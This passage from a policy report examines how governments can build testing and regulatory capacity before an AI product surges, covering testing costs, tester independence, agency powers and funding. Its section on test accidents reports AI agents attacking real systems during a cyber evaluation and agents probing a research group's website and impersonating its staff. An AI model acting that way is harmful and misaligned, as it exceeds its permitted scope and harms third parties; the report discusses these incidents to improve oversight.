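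Suppose a faulty agent can message 20 others and 6% of them copy its mistake. Each faulty agent then misleads 1.2 others on average, and the mistake spreads. In a test with ten agents, it can reach only nine others and misleads about 0.5 on average, so the mistake dies out. A system could therefore pass the small test and still fail once enough agents are connected.

The main obstacle is the computing and time that tests require. Paliskara and colleagues used about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 of their scenarios once with a group of Opus 5 agents, and running every set-up once in sequence would take about 370 hours. Larger tests could be much more expensive because agents can message each other, and the number of possible pairs rises from 120 with 16 agents to almost 1.3 million with 1,600. Cheaper models would reduce the expense, but the results above vary so much between models that a substitute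 might behave differently from the real product.

Companies could release an agent in a few cities or workplaces first and compare them with similar places that don't have it yet. This would show its effects among real users, though real people would also suffer any harm. It works only if companies delay the wider launch until someone has read the results.

### Accidents during tests

Tests of dangerous abilities can cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real systems.

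AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most testing around 1 October. If a dangerous model had spread quickly in those weeks, Britain's main testing body could not have fully examined it.

Private testers have had accidents too. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 during a test by the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. In November Epoch AI proposed minimum standards for testers. AISI's three changes would be a sensible core for such standards, along with a duty to tell outsiders promptly when a test has affected them. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

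Tighter security makes some tests less realistic, because an agent without internet access may look less capable than it is. Testers can build a private imitation of the internet, but this takes extra preparation, so they need to do it before a surge.

### Who pays and who is independent

AI companies decide which outsiders see an unreleased model, and they often pay them as well. A tester that depends on one company for its income has a reason to avoid offending it. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about testers who work inside AI companies. It calls for testers that:

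- no frontier AI company owns or governs
- have no other significant business with those companies
- accept no payment that depends on what they find
- keep full editorial control over their reports

These conditions still allow a company to pay for the test and choose who does it. A levy on large developers, with a public body choosing the testers, would be stronger but would need a law. The letter asks companies to use several testers and let them publish their disagreements, which makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly opinion.

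Company leaders promised in September 2026 to give outside testers access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this access may achieve little if testers get too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is preparing to do this work. It also offers a monitoring product, so the letter's limit on other business could apply to Apollo if a frontier company became a large customer.

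Government testers don't need a company's money, but they face other pressures. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, and the announcement of its DeepSeek results quoted the commerce secretary's conclusion that "American AI dominates". The jailbreak and hijacking results may be sound, and other testers can try to repeat them because the DeepSeek models are public. Repeating a test of an unreleased model requires the company's consent.

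Publishing methods is an important check on any tester. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that testers share enough for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside testers can yet verify companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because no settled methods exist for measuring it.

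At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in model use, while building the network took a team five months. A government that paid testers per test would be funding the cheapest part of the work. To have tests ready when a product takes off, it would need to pay for staff and test-building in years without a surge.

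## Agencies: authority, staff and money before a surge

Thresholds, incident reports and tests achieve little unless an agency has the powers, staff and money to use them, and a government needs far longer to secure some of these than others.

### Which powers take longest

| What an agency needs | What happened without it | How long one government took to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to pause or limit a service | California had to bargain with Cruise over the size of its fleet | New York City could not limit ride-hailing cars until seven years after Uber arrived |
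| Authority to demand data | San Francisco had no trip estimate for about eight years | New York City required trip records three years after Uber arrived |
| Income that grows with use | The fund of America's bank deposit insurer fell below zero in 2009 | New York State's charges on AI developers begin a year after the governor approved the law |
| Technical staff | New York City could not justify its cruising cap in court | New York State's AI office took nine months to announce its first full-time hire |
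| A named office | News of the Medicare breach spent nine days inside the Australian government | Many EU countries missed a one-year deadline for naming their AI authorities |

The top three usually require legislation, so they should come first. Ideally, lawmakers would pass them together, because a second law may not reach a vote until the company has millions of customers who object to it. If they can agree on only one, it should be the authority to demand data, because analysts cannot do much without it and an agency that pauses a service without good evidence may lose in court.

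Some agencies have more authority than they use. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, issued its 2021 order on robotaxi crash reports under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. An agency that checks its existing powers before seeking new ones may save years.

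The power to pause is the most contentious of the five, but an agency can hold it for years without using it. It works best when the agency can pause part of a service, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways and let its city rides continue. It does not work for software such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers.

A pause also requires a technical means of stopping the system. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system. A developer could still refuse to use that ability unless an agency had the legal authority to order a shutdown.

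### Five kinds of agency

| Agency | Start | Staff and money | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission | 1971 | Several hundred staff, city budget | Licenses drivers, vehicles and companies, collects trip records, and can limit the number of cars |
| New York State's DIGIT | First full-time hire announced September 2026, law in force January 2027 | No published staff total or budget, charges on large developers | Collects reports, fines developers that do not register, and can add reporting rules |
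| EU AI Office | 2024, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | About 125 staff in 2025, EU budget | Demands documents, tests models, fines companies, and can order a model off the market |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | More than 100 technical staff, £100 million at the start | None over companies, which give it access voluntarily |
| US Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | No announced staff or budget | Coordinates agencies that have powers of their own |

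An existing licensing body can act soonest, because it already has inspectors, lawyers and a register of companies. The taxi commission began collecting records of ride-hailing trips by extending its rules for vehicles it already licensed. But the city had nothing similar for chatbots, and few places have a licensing body whose work is close to AI.

The UK institute shows how fast a government can build technical skill when it does not have to pass a law first. Ministers announced the money in April 2023, and by February 2024 the institute was testing unreleased models. But it depends on companies' goodwill, and when it finds a dangerous ability, it can only publish the result or warn other parts of government.

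The EU took the slower route, giving the AI Office more than two years to hire and prepare before its enforcement powers began. The office sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after those powers began. This is good evidence for creating an office before its powers start. The preparation cost less than it might have because the Commission could move officials from other departments.

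### DIGIT's first year

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts safety and reporting duties on companies that train the largest AI models. It also created an office to carry out the law. That office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

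| Date | What happened | Days since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul approves the Act on condition that lawmakers amend it | 0 |
| 13 January 2026 | Hochul proposes DIGIT | 25 |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the final version | 98 |
| 21 September 2026 | Hochul announces the first full-time hire, the deputy director Marc Gilman | 276 |
| 10 November 2026 | DIGIT opens registration | 326 |
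| 17 November 2026 | The attorney general announces a unit to enforce the Act | 333 |
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect | 378 |

The law firm Davis Polk gives the date and condition of the first approval, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date of the final signature. Almost three quarters of the 378-day preparation time had passed before the office announced a full-time employee. If use of a product had doubled every three months, it would have grown about 18-fold over those 378 days.

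EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general's unit was still hiring 45 days before the law's start date. The unit will also help the office's other investigators and develop policy, so its staff will not spend all their time on the new law. DIGIT was already taking registrations, and the law's delayed start gave both offices time to prepare. Even so, the first reports may reach very small teams.

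The division of work between DIGIT and the attorney general could slow a response. DIGIT receives incident reports and can fine a developer for failing to register or to pay its share of the costs. But the attorney general has to sue to penalize a missing incident report or a misleading statement about safety. The court can then impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

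DIGIT has no express power to suspend a model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, bars a large developer from operating its most powerful models in the state without a current disclosure statement. But DIGIT's fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The yearly total is less than 0.1% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large", and the daily fine is a tenth of the penalty for running a large ride-hailing company without a licence in New York City.

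The Act lets DIGIT write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able, without a new law, to ask developers to report near misses or hours of agent use. A developer could challenge such a rule in court, and the federal government may challenge the Act itself. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to contest state AI laws. If a court sides with the task force, DIGIT would lose its authority under the Act, though New York would still have the staff.

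One practical advantage of using an existing department is that it may already have a secure way to share information with other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use, which would be faster than building a secure system from scratch. A state without its own AI office could then learn of an incident that New York already knew about.

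### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

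It was created after a summer in which several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. The Associated Press links it instead to a voluntary accord, reached days earlier, in which AI companies agreed to police themselves, so the incidents may not have been the main reason.

A task force of this kind can start work in days because its members already run agencies. The FTC can demand information, and the personnel office could speed up hiring. But the members all have other jobs, and the White House announced no staff or budget. The force is also supposed to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and these aims can conflict. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

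### Fewer specialists, more robotaxis

NHTSA set up a small office for automated vehicles in 2023. In February 2025, the Trump administration's cuts to federal staff removed three of the office's roughly seven employees, according to The Washington Post. NHTSA responded that the agency had grown by about 30% under the previous administration and was still much larger than before. But by the middle of the year, resignation offers had reduced the agency's total staff from about 770 to about 555, Reuters reported.

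Waymo's weekly rides grew from 200,000 in February 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. If the automation office replaced nobody, weekly rides per specialist rose from about 29,000 to 125,000. This ratio is a crude measure of workload, since investigators elsewhere in NHTSA also handle robotaxi cases. But the agency lost experienced people while Waymo was expanding, and a new engineer may need a year or more to become as useful.

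The cuts also raised a conflict of interest, because Elon Musk led the cost-cutting drive while NHTSA was investigating his car company, Tesla. There is no proof that he chose the automation staff because of the investigation. An agency whose staffing depends on a yearly political decision can lose people quickly, whatever the motive, and dedicated funding would give it some protection.

### Income that grows with use

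A fixed fee per company raises little when one company grows very large. In 2019, four ride-hailing companies each owed New York City $380,000 for a two-year licence, about $1.5 million in total. Only Uber and Lyft still hold one, so at the same fee the city would collect $760,000 every two years. A charge of one cent per trip would raise about $2.7 million a year at the December 2025 number of trips, and revenue would grow as trips increased.

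The EU's Digital Services Act links its yearly supervisory fee to user numbers but caps it at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. A company that makes no profit may therefore pay nothing, however many people use its service. Many AI companies lose money while they are growing fastest.

New York State charges large developers a share of DIGIT's operating costs. This protects taxpayers and lets the office expand without a new tax, though the legislature still controls the department's spending. Developers only start paying when the law takes effect, so the charge could not fund the hiring that had to happen beforehand. And if a small company or an open-source agent causes the surge, DIGIT will have more work but no additional developers to charge.

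A charge on use gives an agency a reason to let a product grow, because the agency's income rises with use. Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by putting the extra money into a reserve that the agency may spend only when reports or use pass a stated level.

### Expanding quickly: the banking crisis

Few agencies can justify keeping enough staff for the worst month they will ever face. They can keep a small permanent team and arrange in advance how to enlarge it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays depositors when an American bank fails, had to do this after 2007:

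| Year | Banks that failed | FDIC staff at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | About 4,500 |
| 2008 | 25 | About 5,000 |
| 2009 | 140 | About 6,600 |
| 2010 | 157 | About 8,150 |

The FDIC hired people on fixed terms, brought back retired staff who had worked on earlier failures, opened temporary offices and used contractors to manage failed banks' assets. It kept paying insured depositors throughout. It was less well prepared financially, because a 1996 law had stopped it from charging premiums to most banks for a decade before 2007. In late 2009 it had to collect three years of premiums in advance, about $46 billion.

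In 2020, the FDIC's independent inspector general evaluated the agency's readiness for another crisis. The evaluation identified seven things a prepared agency needs, including written plans, training, exercises and a way of acting on lessons. It found that the FDIC had not fully established them. An agency can apparently come through one crisis and still not be fully ready for the next. AI regulators would start further behind, since the FDIC knew exactly what its extra staff would do and could bring back people who had done it before.

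### Arrangements to make in advance

Universities, other regulators and testing companies can lend experts to an agency if both sides have already settled pay, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. AI Brief's *White House orders faster AI adoption across national security agencies* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum calls for a "Strategic Reserve" of outside AI experts to help military and intelligence agencies use AI. A reserve for oversight would need stricter rules, because many of the best-qualified people work for the companies an agency would be examining. Security checks can take months, so experts should complete them before an agency needs their help.

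An agency can sign standing contracts with testing laboratories or data firms that set prices, security rules and ownership of results in advance, and pay most of the money only when it orders work. The contracts should guarantee a response time, because several agencies might hire the same small laboratory and need it during the same surge.

**Emergency rules with an end date.** In New York, a state agency can generally adopt an emergency rule for up to 90 days, then renew it for shorter periods while it prepares a permanent one. DIGIT could draft such rules now and leave the product's name blank. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes setting conditions in advance, so that tighter access controls, independent review or suspension start automatically when certain incidents occur or certain abilities appear. It also proposes that institutions review the arrangements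 every three or six months. Nobody has tested this framework, and a badly chosen condition could suspend a harmless service.

South Korea's experience shows that emergency powers can save time. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, it changed its law so that officials could quickly authorise unapproved diagnostic tests. It found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020 and authorised a commercial test 15 days later, on 4 February.

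A drill can be as simple as sending a fake incident report to the public address and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can act. Services Australia might have found its nine-day delay this way. But agencies still have to fix the weaknesses that drills find. Britain simulated a severe flu pandemic in 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, and concluded that it was not sufficiently prepared. By June 2020, officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Covid-19 was caused by a different virus, so even those eight addressed a somewhat different emergency.

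### The case against early agencies

An early agency may prepare for the wrong harm, and organisations tend to keep finding reasons to do the work they hired people for. New York's Act may already have this problem, because its definition of an incident would probably exclude all four of the 2026 agent incidents compared earlier. DIGIT will open with forms and procedures for deaths and billion-dollar losses, while the events so far have been break-ins and false submissions that physically hurt nobody.

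Early rules can also protect existing companies. New York City froze the number of taxi permits in 1937 and had fewer of them in the mid-1990s than in 1937. By 2014, a permit sold for more than $1 million. Owners had a strong reason to oppose new permits, and passengers in the outer boroughs struggled for decades to find a taxi. A similar limit on AI services could leave today's largest developers without serious competition.

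Building capacity early also risks preparing for a surge that never comes, since most new products do not take off. Staff who have little to do lose their skills or leave, and their tests go out of date within months. The same money could pay for food inspectors, whose work is certain to be needed.

The most serious objection is the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A small AI office would deal with the same few developers every week, learn most of what it knows from them and recruit from the same pool of experts. If those developers also fund the office, they have another source of influence. The industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed DIGIT as a "forward-thinking move" the day Hochul proposed it. The praise may mean that the plan was sensible, or that it suited existing companies.

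Evidence from drug regulation suggests that the terms of industry funding matter more than the funding itself. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and his colleagues found in 2003 that more staff led to faster reviews, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. But the fee agreements set deadlines for reviews. In a 2008 study, Carpenter and other colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, a conclusion the agency disputed. An AI office could take companies' money without letting them negotiate how fast it must work.

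### When watching turns into restricting

Much of the case against creating agencies early applies only to early restrictions. If an agency only collects data and trains staff, a wrong guess wastes some of its money and creates some paperwork for companies, and it can correct its forms the following year. It gives incumbents little protection because it does not decide who may enter the market. DIGIT charges only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which if anything favours smaller rivals.

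Registration and licensing are less distinct than they look, because the law often makes reporting a condition of doing business. New York's disclosure statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, yet a large developer may not operate without filing it. The state could make registration more like a licence by raising the $1,000 daily fine or adding requirements to the form.

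Capacity also makes restriction easier. New York City began collecting ride-hailing trip records in 2014 and later used them to help write the cruising cap. Its one-year pause on vehicle licences in 2018 led to a limit that was still in force in 2026. A company that opposed trip reporting in 2014 because it feared a cap would have been right to expect one, though elected councillors voted for the power to impose the limit, and it may well be good policy. DIGIT had not enforced any rules when Hochul said the state could look into a "kill switch" for AI, according to Spangler.

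Lawmakers can slow this drift by requiring a separate decision, with published reasons and an end date, before an agency restricts anything. The data duties would continue after a restriction expired. But an end date only forces officials to decide again, and those officials will usually include the people who run the restriction.

### Idle capacity against delay: an illustration

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government can have no AI office, a small one with data powers and standing contracts, or a full one. The small office costs $2 million a year and the full one $10 million. Effective oversight starts 15 months after a surge begins if there is no office, six months after if there is a small one, and immediately if there is a full one.

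Suppose that the product causes $5 million of preventable harm in its first three months, and that this doubles every three months as use grows. The harm before oversight starts is then:

no office: 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = $155 million

small office: 5 + 10 = $15 million

The expected cost per year is the cost of the office plus the yearly chance of a surge multiplied by that harm:

| Chance of a surge each year | No office | Small office | Full office |
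|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.6 million | $2.2 million | $10 million |
| 5% | $7.8 million | $2.8 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $31 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The small office is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a surge is above about 1.4%, or one surge every 70 years. The full office beats the small one only if the chance is above 53%. Most of the benefit comes from shortening the delay from 15 months to six, because much more harm occurs late in the delay than early in it.

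Slower growth weakens the case. If use doubles every six months, the small office needs a surge about every 22 years to pay for itself. At the original growth rate, if the office restricted a harmless product once in 20 years, at a cost of $50 million to users, its yearly cost would rise by $2.5 million and it would need a surge about every 31 years.

The result depends most on how much harm oversight can prevent. If it prevents just a tenth of the harm in the example, the small office is worth funding only if a surge happens about every seven years or more often. Agencies have little evidence of how much harm AI oversight can prevent, but they could collect some by recording, after each incident, what an earlier warning would have changed.
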